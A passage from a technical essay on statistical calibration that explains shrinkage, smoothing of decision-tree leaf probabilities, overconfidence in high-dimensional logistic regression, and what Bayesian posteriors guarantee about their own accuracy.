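The raw frequencies are also overconfident. They vary for two reasons, because the groups differ (variance 0.05) and because the samples are small (variance 0.019), so their total variance is 0.069. Sampling noise is unrelated to the true probabilities, so the covariance between a raw frequency and its true probability is just 0.05. The slope of the straight line that best predicts the truth from the estimate is the covariance divided by the variance of the estimate:

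$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.019} = 0.72.$$

If one group's raw frequency is 0.10 higher than another's, its true probability is only about 0.07 higher on average. Over many such samples, groups with no positives in ten cases have an average true probability of 0.12, and groups with nine positives average 0.68. Although each raw frequency is an unbiased estimate of its own group's true probability, the highest frequencies are too high on average and the lowest are too low.

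This is a calibration slope on the probability scale. Medical researchers usually compute it on the log-odds scale, using the logarithm of p/(1 − p). *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) does this with simulated patients whose true risks are known. On either scale, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

Stigler (1990) explains the apparent paradox with an idea that Francis Galton had in the 1880s. Two regression lines connect the truth and the estimate. The line that predicts the estimate from the truth has a slope of 1, which is why the raw frequency seems a natural choice. But the researcher knows the estimate and wants to predict the truth, which requires the other line, with its lower slope. Stigler notes that the educational psychologist Truman Kelley was already pulling test scores towards the average for this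 reason in 1923.

The posterior mean gives the raw frequency a weight of w = 10/13.8, which is also 0.72. The best-fitting line is by definition the linear adjustment with the smallest squared error, and applying it makes the slope of the truth on the new estimates 1. So the shrinkage that minimises squared error also removes the general overconfidence. Stronger shrinkage would raise the slope above 1 and make the estimates underconfident. Even with a slope of 1, estimates can still be miscalibrated at particular values. For example, shrinkage turns nine positives in ten into an estimate of 0.76, which is still above the actual average of 0.68, because four distinct probabilities do not form a Beta distribution.

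With 100 cases per group, the raw error is 0.0019 and the slope is 0.05/0.0519 = 0.96. Shrinkage lowers the error only to 0.00183. Little overconfidence remains because the variance that caused it is now small.

### Estimating the prior from the groups

The calculation above used a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.05, which the researcher would not know. She can estimate both from the raw frequencies. Their average estimates the mean. Their variance includes sampling noise, which she can estimate with p(1 − p)/n and subtract to estimate the variance of the true probabilities. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes.

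Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied shrinkage to the batting averages of 18 baseball players. They used each player's average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average over the rest of the season, which they treated as a stand-in for his true probability of a hit. They transformed the averages to have the same sampling variance, then estimated that noise accounted for 79% of the variance between players. Each prediction therefore gave a weight of 0.21 to the player's own average and 0.79 to the group average. This is equivalent to using a Beta prior that adds roughly 170 at-bats at the group average to each player's record.

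The total squared error on the transformed scale fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions were closer to the later averages for 15 of the 18 players. On the original scale, the typical error fell from about 0.065 to 0.035. One exception was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. His early average was 0.400, the method predicted 0.290, and he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season.

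Clemente's case shows that shrinkage can make an individual estimate worse even when it reduces the total error. James and Stein proved in 1961 that, for normally distributed measurements with equal noise, shrinking three or more estimates lowers their total expected squared error whatever the true values are. (Shrinking towards the estimated average, as here, requires at least four.) However, the expected error of an individual estimate can rise severalfold. Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far shrinkage could move any player's estimate. With one such limit, Clemente's prediction rose to 0.351, and the total error was still about a third of that of the raw averages.

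The amount of shrinkage should also depend on each group's sample size. Efron and Morris applied the method to the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above the level expected for its residents' ages, but its estimate was so noisy that the method cut the excess to 3.5%, moving the city from first to twelfth. The city with the second-highest rate had a much more precise estimate, so its excess fell only from 21% to 19%.

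Stan's tutorial, which reanalyses the baseball data, calls this compromise partial pooling. Complete pooling would give all 18 players the same probability, about 0.27, and no pooling would estimate each player entirely from his own record. The tutorial models the players' probabilities as draws from a Beta distribution whose mean and concentration have their own priors. The less the players seem to differ, the more the model pulls their estimates together. The posterior also reflects uncertainty about how much they differ.

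That uncertainty can be large when data are scarce. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) discusses medical models in which researchers estimate one shrinkage factor and apply it to all the coefficients. This improves the calibration slope on average, but in small samples the estimated factor is noisy and makes the slope vary more from one sample to the next. The chance of getting an acceptable model may therefore not improve.

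### Smoothing the leaves of a decision tree

Decision trees estimate many probabilities from small samples. A tree sorts cases by a series of questions about their features, such as whether a patient is over 60, until each case reaches an end point called a leaf. The predicted probability at a leaf is normally the raw frequency of positives among the training cases there. If all five training cases at a leaf are positive, the tree predicts 1.0 for every later case that reaches it.

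Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, use this example to introduce the Laplace correction, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which changes the prediction to 6/7, or 0.86. With C classes, the correction is (k + 1)/(n + C). Laplace published the rule in 1814, and Provost and Domingos credit Niblett with bringing it into machine learning in 1987. Trees with the correction ranked cases better than trees without it on 21 of 25 datasets, equally well on 2 and worse on 2. The measure was the probability that a random member of the class receives a higher prediction than a random non-member. This measure is insensitive to calibration. The correction changes the ranking because it moves small leaves further towards one half than large ones, so that 5 positives out of 5 no longer outrank 98 out of 100.

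One half is a poor target when the class is rare. In 1990 Cestnik proposed the m-estimate,

$$\frac{k + m\,p_a}{n+m},$$

where p_a is a prior probability, typically the class rate in the whole training set, and m sets its weight. It is the posterior mean under a Beta prior with a = m·p_a and b = m(1 − p_a). In Cestnik (2019), in *Revisiting the Optimal Probability Estimator from Small Samples for Data Mining*, the raw frequency and the Laplace correction appear as special cases, with m = 0 and with m = 2 and p_a = 0.5. Cestnik counts a sample as small if it has fewer than four positives or fewer than four negatives. Beyond that, the average errors of the various estimators differ by less than about 0.01. Reaching four of each takes about 10 cases on average when p = 0.5 and 20 when p = 0.2. For p = 0.05 it would take about 80.

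Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, compared the corrections on records of past donors to a charity, about 5% of whom gave again when asked. They recommend choosing m so that m times the class rate is about 10, which gives m = 200 here. A decision-tree leaf containing ten people, one of whom gave again, has a raw frequency of 0.10. The Laplace correction raises it to 0.17, further from the overall rate, while the m-estimate lowers it to 0.052.

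Zadrozny and Elkan trained the trees on 95,412 people and tested them on another 96,367. The Brier score was 0.0511 with raw frequencies, 0.0505 with the Laplace correction and 0.0478 with the m-estimate. (The published scores are twice as large, as in Brier's original definition.) Randomness in the outcomes adds the same expected amount to each score, so the m-estimate reduced the squared error from the true probabilities by about 0.0033 compared with raw frequencies. But predicting the overall rate for everyone scored 0.0480, which is better than the raw tree and only slightly worse than the tree with the m-estimate.

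The gains look larger when measured in money. Zadrozny and Elkan simulated sending a letter only to people whose expected donation exceeded its 68-cent cost. This policy earned $10,538 with raw frequencies, $12,601 with the Laplace correction and $13,897 with the m-estimate, while writing to everybody earned $10,560. On a second dataset, where about 6% of cases belonged to the class, the Laplace correction worsened the Brier score slightly, from 0.0571 to 0.0577, and the m-estimate improved it to 0.0555.

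The beta-binomial calculation assumes that the group was fixed before anyone saw the outcomes. Tree-growing algorithms choose splits to make the leaves as pure as possible, which pushes the observed frequencies towards 0 and 1. *Decision Tree Induction Systems* (2013) objects to the Laplace correction because the tree has already been fitted to the data at its leaves. For example, if ten candidate leaves each have ten cases and a true probability of 0.3, the highest raw frequency among them averages about 0.53, and the Laplace correction only lowers it to 0.52. Shrinkage towards the overall rate helps more, but a value of m that suits random samples will be too small for leaves selected for their purity.

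A leaf's ancestors in the tree offer a more specific prior than the overall rate. If a leaf has fewer than 200 cases, Zadrozny and Elkan's "curtailment" uses the frequency at its nearest ancestor that has at least 200. Combining curtailment with the m-estimate lowered the Brier score on the donor data slightly further, to 0.0476, and raised the profit to $14,741. *Bayesian post-hoc regularization of random forests* (2023) applies a similar idea to forests, which average many trees. The method starts from a Beta prior and adds the class counts at each step from the root to the leaf, so the larger groups near the root dominate. No such adjustment can give different estimates to cases in the same leaf. *MOB-ESP and other Improvements in Probability Estimation* (2012) lists this as a separate weakness of trees. It is a source of grouping loss, which smoothing does not remove.

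The m-estimate is still used, for example in *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026), which extracts short lists of if-then rules from large collections of trees and gives each rule a probability. An earlier method used raw frequencies, which were often extreme for rules covering few cases, and its search favoured rules whose frequencies were high by luck. *RCProb* calculates its final probabilities by combining an estimate built from the rule's separate conditions with an m-estimate whose prior comes from the original trees, and it relies more on the m-estimate when a rule has little data. Across 23 datasets, the median reduction in log loss was 71.9% for random forests and 62.5% for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Smoothing does not explain the whole reduction, because *RCProb* also changed how the search chose rules. Log loss also rewards smoothing more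 than the Brier score does, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

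## Estimating probabilities from many features

Shrinking each group's frequency works when every group has at least a few cases. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations, most of which will contain no cases at all. Modellers therefore use formulas whose parameters all cases share, so that patients with one set of features also supply information about patients with another. The standard formula in medicine is logistic regression. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), is a weighted sum of the features:

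$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = x^\top\beta, \quad\text{so}\quad p(x) = g(x^\top\beta) \quad\text{with}\quad g(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The list x contains a 1 followed by the features, and β contains their weights, called coefficients. The coefficient of the 1 is the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 2 to a probability of 0.88. Most software reports the maximum likelihood estimate β̂, the value of β that makes the observed outcomes most probable. If p(x) has the assumed form, the error in a large sample is almost entirely variance. Otherwise, some bias remains no matter how many cases there are.

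### The variance of a predicted probability

Write p_i for the probability of training case i and y_i for its outcome. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is the sum of (y_i − p_i)x_i over the training cases. Differentiating again gives minus the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)x_i x_iᵀ, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. The sharper the peak, the more precisely the data determine β. According to the classical theory, β̂ is approximately normal around β in large samples, and its covariance matrix is the inverse of this curvature:

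$$\Sigma = \Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The estimated log-odds for a new case x are xᵀβ̂, and their variance is xᵀΣx. The slope of g at probability p is p(1 − p), so a small error in the log-odds becomes an error p(1 − p) times as large in the probability. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) \approx [p(1-p)]^2\; x^\top\Sigma x.$$

In a model with only an intercept, Σ is 1/(np(1 − p)) and the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the variance of a raw frequency.

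Each extra case adds a term to the sum inside Σ, so doubling the sample roughly halves the variance. The effect of the number of features follows from adding up the log-odds variances of the training cases, with weights p_i(1 − p_i):

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top\Sigma x_i = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\big) = k,$$

where k is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. Dividing by n shows that the variance of a prediction, as a multiple of p(1 − p), averages k/n over the training cases. For a raw frequency the multiple is 1/n. A model with 20 features therefore needs about 21 times as many cases to match the precision with which a researcher could estimate a single rate.

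The variance also depends on x. Suppose a model has one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its 100 training cases all have true probabilities near 0.5. The estimated log-odds for a case with feature value z then have a variance of (1 + z²)/25. The standard error is 0.20 for a case at the mean and 0.63 for a case three standard deviations from it, or about 0.05 and 0.16 as probabilities.

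The factor [p(1 − p)]² can make predictions for unusual cases look more precise than they are. An error of 1 in the log-odds shifts a probability of 0.5 by about 0.23. The same error shifts a probability of 0.01 by about 0.01 to 0.02, but it still changes the odds of the rare event by a factor of 2.7.

### Plug-in prediction and posterior mean

Under a flat prior, which favours no value of β, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. Its normal approximation has mean β̂ and covariance Σ, so the log-odds η of a new case are normal with mean μ = xᵀβ̂ and variance s² = xᵀΣx. The plug-in prediction is g(μ), which does not depend on s. The posterior mean is the average of g(η) over this normal distribution.

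If the estimated log-odds are 2 with a standard error of 1, the plug-in prediction is 0.88. The probability is 0.95 one standard error above the estimate, where the log-odds are 3, and 0.73 one standard error below, where they are 1. These two probabilities average 0.84. The average is below 0.88 because the curve flattens near 1, so a step down lowers the probability more than a step up raises it. The posterior mean, which averages over the whole normal distribution, is also 0.84. With a standard error of 0.5, it is 0.87.

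The direction of the pull is the same for every positive μ. Pair each value μ + t with the equally likely value μ − t, and consider the average probability of the pair:

$$h(t) = \tfrac12\big[g(\mu+t) + g(\mu-t)\big], \qquad h'(t) = \tfrac12\big[g'(\mu+t) - g'(\mu-t)\big].$$

The derivative g′ is largest at 0 and symmetric around it, and μ + t is further from 0 than μ − t. So h′ is negative, and h falls from g(μ) at t = 0 towards 0.5 as t grows. The posterior mean therefore lies between 0.5 and the plug-in prediction, and greater uncertainty brings it closer to 0.5. The same argument shows that the posterior mean exceeds the plug-in prediction when μ is negative. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, describe this pull correctly in words but print the inequality for positive log-odds backwards.

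A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs only the posterior mean of π, the probability that the patient will have the event without treatment. Suppose treatment gives a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the event and does harm C to one who would not. The expected net benefit at probability π is πB − (1 − π)C. Because this is linear in π, averaging it over the posterior gives the same expression with the posterior mean in place of π. The doctor should therefore treat when the posterior mean exceeds C/(B + C).

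### MacKay's approximation

The average of g over a normal distribution has no exact formula. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, called the adjustment "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs. The approximation now named after him uses only μ and s. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by replacing g with a rescaled normal curve Φ(λη), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At 0, the slope of g is 1/4 and the slope of Φ(λη) is λ/√(2π). Setting these equal gives λ² = π/8, where π is now the mathematical constant.

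The average of Φ does have an exact formula. Φ(λη) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below λη. Write η = μ + sW, where W is another standard normal variable. Then the average of Φ(λη) is the probability that Z − λsW is below λμ. The variable Z − λsW is normal with variance 1 + λ²s², so

$$E[\Phi(\lambda\eta)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda\mu}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 s^2}}\right).$$

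Switching back from Φ to g gives

$$E[g(\eta)] \approx g\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

For log-odds of 2 and a standard error of 1, MacKay's formula divides 2 by 1.18 and returns 0.845, which agrees with numerical integration to three decimal places. The formula is less accurate for rare events, because g approaches 0 more slowly than the normal curve does. At log-odds of −4 with a standard error of 1, the plug-in prediction is 0.018, the posterior mean is 0.028 and the formula gives 0.033.

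### The drift of the average prediction

Maximum likelihood makes the average prediction equal the observed event rate in the training sample, because the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the intercept, the sum of y_i − p_i, is zero at the best fit. Moderated predictions lose this property. Moderation pulls predictions toward 0.5, so when an event is rare, it raises nearly all of them. If 2 of 100 patients die and the model has only an intercept, the plug-in prediction is 0.02. Its log-odds are −3.89 with a standard error of 0.71, and averaging over that normal distribution gives 0.025, a quarter more than the observed death rate.

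The normal approximation causes this drift. With a flat prior on the log-odds, the exact posterior for the death rate is Beta(2, 98), and its mean is 0.02. On the log-odds scale, this posterior has a longer tail away from zero, which offsets the pull towards 0.5. The exact posterior means also match the observed rate on average with any number of features. If the likelihood L vanishes as the coefficients go to infinity, its derivative with respect to the intercept integrates to zero over all β. That derivative is L times the sum of y_i − p_i, so the posterior average of the sum is zero, and the exact posterior means add up to the number of events. In Sadatsafavi and Riley's simulations, a model that sampled from the exact posterior kept its average prediction close to the observed rate, while the normal approximations drifted.

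Applying the same argument to the other coefficients gives a stronger result. Let m_i be the exact posterior mean for training case i under a flat prior, and let f_i be its plug-in prediction, with log-odds μ_i. Both sets of predictions satisfy the same equations, so the sum of (m_i − f_i)μ_i is zero. Exact averaging therefore cannot move every training prediction towards 0.5, because moves towards 0.5 must be balanced by moves away from it. The general shift towards 0.5 under a flat prior comes from centring a symmetric distribution on β̂, which has an effect like a mild prior. A modeller who uses the exact posterior and wants less extreme predictions needs a prior that favours small coefficients.

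### Shrinkage priors for coefficients

The ridge prior gives each coefficient except the intercept a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, so a larger λ shrinks the coefficients more. Modellers usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the sample and testing it on the rest. A Bayesian analysis can estimate λ from the same data and carry the uncertainty about it into the posterior. One λ for all coefficients makes sense only if the features have comparable scales, so Sadatsafavi and Riley advise standardising them first.

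With the log-F(m, m) prior, the modeller sets the prior's strength directly by choosing m. The prior is the distribution that a coefficient would have if it were the log-odds of a probability with a Beta(m/2, m/2) distribution. Like the Beta prior for a single rate, it can therefore be interpreted as imaginary cases. For each feature, the modeller adds two records in which that feature is 1 and everything else, including the intercept column, is 0. One record has the event, the other does not, and each has weight m/2. Ordinary software can then fit the model. With m = 2, the prior puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/39 and 39, and with m = 5, between 1/7.1 and 7.1. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when the feature rises by one unit, so the same prior is far weaker for age in years than for age in decades.

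The Jeffreys prior has no setting to choose. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the curvature matrix, and it does not depend on the units of the features. David Firth proposed it to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples. Unlike the usual ridge and log-F priors, it also shrinks the intercept. In a model with only an intercept, it is equivalent to a Beta(½, ½) prior, so 2 deaths among 100 patients give 2.5/101, or 0.025. When events are rare, shrinking the intercept raises the average prediction, and moderation under the normal approximation raises it further.

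Sadatsafavi and Riley compare the priors in a model with seven predictor coefficients, using data from 500 heart-attack patients, 27 of whom died within 30 days. Their example patient, Sam, is 61 and has a fast pulse and low blood pressure.

| Prior | What sets its strength | Shrinks the intercept | Sam's plug-in risk | Sam's posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | no shrinkage | no | 0.032 | 0.036 |
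| Jeffreys | fixed by formula | yes | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Log-F(2,2) | the researcher | no | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Ridge | the data | no | 0.044 | 0.048 |

If doctors treat at a risk of 4%, whether Sam gets treatment depends on the method. Nobody knows Sam's true risk, so the comparison cannot show which estimate is best. The 95% interval under the flat prior runs from 0.011 to 0.085. The priors affected the coefficients differently. The log-F prior lowered the coefficient for an uncommon location of the heart attack from 1.17 to 0.81 but left the coefficient for a year of age at 0.069. The ridge prior cut the age coefficient to 0.047.

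### When the number of features grows with the sample

The classical covariance Σ comes from a limit in which the sample grows while the number of features stays fixed. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) examines what happens when the two grow in proportion. In its simulations with 4,000 cases and 800 independent, normally distributed features, the estimated coefficients were about 1.5 times the true ones. The standard deviation of an estimate was 4.75, but the classical formula predicted 2.66, which understates the variance by a factor of about three. The paper's theory predicts both the factor of 1.5 and the standard deviation of 4.75 from the ratio of features to cases and the variance of the true log-odds, which was 5 in the simulations.

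The theory describes the fitted log-odds of a new case as α times the true log-odds plus independent noise. With variance 5 for the true log-odds and v for the noise, the slope of the truth on the fitted values is

$$\frac{5\alpha}{5\alpha^2 + v}.$$

Sur and Candès report the constants for two ratios, and these determine how overconfident the predictions are.

| Cases per feature | Inflation α | Noise variance v | Slope | Class rate among cases predicted 0.9 |
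|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Sampling noise alone would push the slope below 1, as it did for raw frequencies, and the inflation lowers it further.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression can be systematically overconfident even when the logistic formula is correct. They assumed independent, normal features and a fit with no penalty. When the number of features d and the number of cases n are both large but d/n is small, the class rate is lower than every prediction above 0.5 by roughly a constant times d/n. By symmetry, predictions below 0.5 are too low. In classical theory, where d stays fixed as n grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely because random error in the fit outweighs the systematic error. Bai and colleagues'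 simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 cases closely matched the d/n formula. They also found overconfidence in logistic regression on 25,000 photographs, each with 3,072 features that were not normally distributed.

Whether the fitted model is overconfident depends on the shape of the curve linking log-odds to probability. The model is overconfident when the curve bends downwards above 0.5, as the logistic curve always does. Bai and colleagues constructed a curve that initially bends upwards above 0.5, and the model fitted with it was underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

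The inflation does not seem to be limited to normal features. Sur and Candès also found it with features that take the values 0, 1 and 2, like genetic variants, and *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated features. The theory does require that maximum likelihood have a solution. If some weighted sum of the features separates the two classes perfectly, the coefficients grow without bound and the predictions go to 0 and 1. When the features are unrelated to the class, this happens in large samples once there are fewer than two cases per feature, and informative features raise that threshold. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* points out that perfect separation is possible in any finite sample.

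Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, compared a fitted logistic classifier with the ideal Bayesian one in the same kind of limit. They drew the true weights from a normal distribution and used the normal cumulative distribution function Φ to set the label probabilities. The Bayesian classifier uses the correct prior and noise level and averages over the posterior. In this model the averaging identity behind MacKay's approximation is exact, so the Bayesian classifier divides its score by a factor that grows with the uncertainty about the weights. They proved that this classifier is calibrated at every predicted probability, while the logistic classifier without a penalty was overconfident.

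With ten cases per feature, the logistic classifier mislabelled 17.4% of new cases and the Bayesian one 17.3%, so the difference in their probabilities would not have been visible from error rates alone. Someone who knew the true weights would have mislabelled 14.8%. The Bayesian predictions were calibrated but still scattered around the true probabilities because the sample was limited.

A ridge penalty reduced the logistic classifier's overconfidence, but too strong a penalty made it underconfident. Clarté and colleagues found that choosing the penalty by log loss usually gave better calibration than choosing it by error rate. But in the settings they plotted, choosing by log loss also left more variation in the Bayesian probabilities among cases with the same prediction. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) derives how the calibration error and refinement error of penalised logistic regression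 each vary with the penalty.

Clarté and colleagues' Bayesian classifier uses the distribution that generated the weights as its prior, which real modellers do not know. Sáenz and Sur (2026), in *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out*, study priors that may be wrong. They prove that when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases, the posterior does not concentrate around the true coefficients and the prior's influence never disappears. In one example, every true coefficient was +1 or −1 but the prior was a standard normal distribution. The posterior mean of the coefficients still had a much smaller squared error than the maximum likelihood estimate at every ratio of features to cases that they examined. The features are independent with equal variances, so a smaller squared error in the coefficients also means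 a smaller squared error in the log-odds. The theory requires a smooth prior with a single peak and light tails, and assumes that a system of equations has a unique solution.

Calibration is possible without a prior. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) estimate the angle between the fitted and true weights from the training data. They then rescale the fitted score and average the link function over added normal noise, using more noise for a larger angle. With normal features whose covariance is known, the result is calibrated in the limit, and no other function of the fitted score has a smaller squared error against the true probabilities. The remaining error is grouping loss. With five cases per feature in Sur and Candès's setting, the true log-odds of cases with the same fitted score have a standard deviation of 1.2. If their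 average is 1, log-odds one standard deviation below and above it correspond to true probabilities of 0.45 and 0.90.

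## What a Bayesian posterior guarantees about its own accuracy

The Bayesian classifier that Clarté and colleagues studied was calibrated because its prior was the distribution that had generated the true weights. More generally, if the prior and the model are both right, the posterior mean is calibrated, and the posterior variance equals the expected squared error of that mean. The researcher then knows how accurate her estimates are on average without seeing any true probabilities. This result requires neither a large sample nor normal features.

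### The guarantee and its proof

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, and let p_θ(x) be the class probability that they imply for features x. Suppose that the true θ comes from the prior, that the training sample D comes from the model with that θ, and that a new case with features x then belongs to the class with probability p_θ(x). The posterior mean and variance for the new case are

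$$m = E[p_\theta(x) \mid D, x], \qquad V = \mathrm{Var}(p_\theta(x) \mid D, x).$$

Imagine repeating the whole process many times, with a new θ each time. Among the repetitions that happen to produce the same D and x, the values of θ follow the posterior, because that is the distribution Bayes' rule computes. Over those repetitions, the average squared gap between p_θ(x) and its mean m is the variance:

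$$E\big[(m - p_\theta(x))^2 \mid D, x\big] = V.$$

In the same repetitions, a share m of the new cases belong to the class. As in the proof that p(x) itself is calibrated, pooling all the repetitions in which m equals some value q leaves the class rate at q:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid m = q) = q.$$

The sample size does not appear in either step, so the result holds for ten cases as well as for ten million.

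Both statements hold on average over the prior, but they can fail for a particular θ. For a single rate with a Beta(2,2) prior and ten cases, the posterior variance is p̂(1 − p̂)/15.

| True p | Average posterior variance | Expected squared error of posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0096 | 0.0190 |
| 0.3 | 0.0146 | 0.0140 |
| 0.5 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| Drawn from the prior | 0.0143 | 0.0143 |

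If the event is rare, the posterior variance is on average only half the actual error. Calibration also fails when the true rate p is fixed. If p is 0.3 and a researcher happens to see five positives in ten, her posterior mean is 0.5, but the class rate among future cases is still 0.3. Her estimates are calibrated only over many problems whose true rates follow the prior. Clarté and colleagues could prove calibration for a single set of true weights because, with very many features, almost every draw from the prior gives the same calibration curve.

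### Forecasters who expect to be calibrated

Dawid's 1982 paper proves a related theorem that does not assume a true θ. A forecaster starts with a probability distribution over everything that might happen, and each day he announces the probability of rain tomorrow, given all that he has seen so far. He is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. A critic then picks a test set of days, for example all days with a forecast near 30%. The only restriction is that the critic must decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster assigns probability one to the claim that, if the test set goes on forever, the gap between the share of rainy days in it and the average forecast for those days shrinks to zero.

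The proof looks at the outcome (0 or 1) minus the forecast on each selected day. According to the forecaster, this difference averages zero given the past. Divide the first difference by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total. An outcome of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds

$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24}.$$

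A running total with no drift and bounded variance converges, and Kronecker's lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the differences goes to zero.

The theorem describes the forecaster's beliefs, and Dawid found its consequences awkward. If the maximum temperature exceeds the forecaster's median on 80% of days over many years, he must treat this as a fluke, because his own distribution gives it a probability of practically zero. If he corrects his forecasts based on this record, he is no longer coherent. Dawid recommended that he correct them anyway, and change his distribution when it conflicts with reality, as he would any statistical system. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is only a mild demand for consistency. For example, a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, even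 though his forecasts will soon be wrong.

A forecaster can also pass a simple calibration test with a wrong model. The forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2) assumes that days are independent and share one unknown chance of rain. If the share of rainy days settles at some value, the forecasts settle there too, so they are calibrated whether or not the days are independent. Suppose that rain follows a Markov chain, with an 80% chance after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry day. Half of all days are then rainy, so the forecasts settle at 0.5 and are calibrated overall, but not on the days after rain, when the rate is 0.8. Measured against the true probabilities given yesterday's weather, the forecasts have a squared error of 0.09, all of it grouping loss, even though the posterior variance of the supposed single rate shrinks to zero.

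Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be calibrated in every possible world, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved on a single page that none can. For any coherent forecaster, consider a world in which the chance of rain depends on his forecast q. It is q + ½ if q is at most one half, and 1 − q otherwise. Rain then follows 80% of his 30% forecasts and 30% of his 70% forecasts, and no forecast matches its rate. Real weather does not respond to forecasts like this, so the result is no evidence that Bayesian forecasts are miscalibrated in practice. But it rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth. (Foster and Hart's point that a forecaster can always achieve a small calibration score does not contradict this, because that forecaster randomises, and the chance of rain cannot depend on a forecast that he has not yet drawn.)

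Dawid's forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A classifier usually gets no such feedback, because it is trained once and then applied to thousands of cases. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems for both situations. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if he regards them as independent. He does not regard cases that share an unknown θ as independent, because each outcome carries information about θ and therefore about the other cases.

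*Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) gives a simple example of this. The posterior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation is normal with mean θ and variance 1. Averaged over the posterior, an observation is negative with probability 0.5. If the true θ is 0.5, which is quite likely under the posterior, only 31% of observations are negative, and collecting more test data does not close the gap between 50% and 31%. Conversely, if the observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, every predicted probability is calibrated even though no value of θ gives that distribution.

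Calibration error matters even for Bayesian models, because a person who acts on 0.5 when the rate is 0.31 suffers the consequences of the error, so Gopal goes too far in concluding that it is the wrong measure for them. But the error does not show that the model is wrong. The share of negative observations depends on θ, and if θ follows this posterior, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 31% is not unusual. Gopal proposes instead to draw one θ from the posterior, simulate a whole test set from it, calculate the calibration error and repeat. The model is in doubt only if the actual calibration error is unusual among the simulated ones.

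### When the model is wrong

Dawid's paper also gives conditions under which a Bayesian forecaster will be calibrated. If the true distribution belongs to his model and his prior does not rule it out, the posterior concentrates around it. A model is misspecified if none of its parameter values gives the true distribution. In that case, according to the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), the posterior concentrates around the parameter value whose distribution is nearest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with that distribution instead of the true one. A larger sample reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally does not correct for a wrong model.

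In the four-group population, groups A, B, C and D have true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose a modeller wrongly assumes that A and B share one rate and that C and D share another, and gives each shared rate a uniform prior.

| Training cases per pair | Average posterior variance | Expected squared error from p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0087 | 0.0187 |
| 200 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

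The posterior variance is nearly half of the actual error with 20 cases per pair, but only about 1% of it with 2,000. The posterior remains accurate about the average rates in the two pairs, which are 0.2 and 0.6. The remaining error of 0.01 is grouping loss, which the posterior cannot include because every parameter value in the model sets it to zero.

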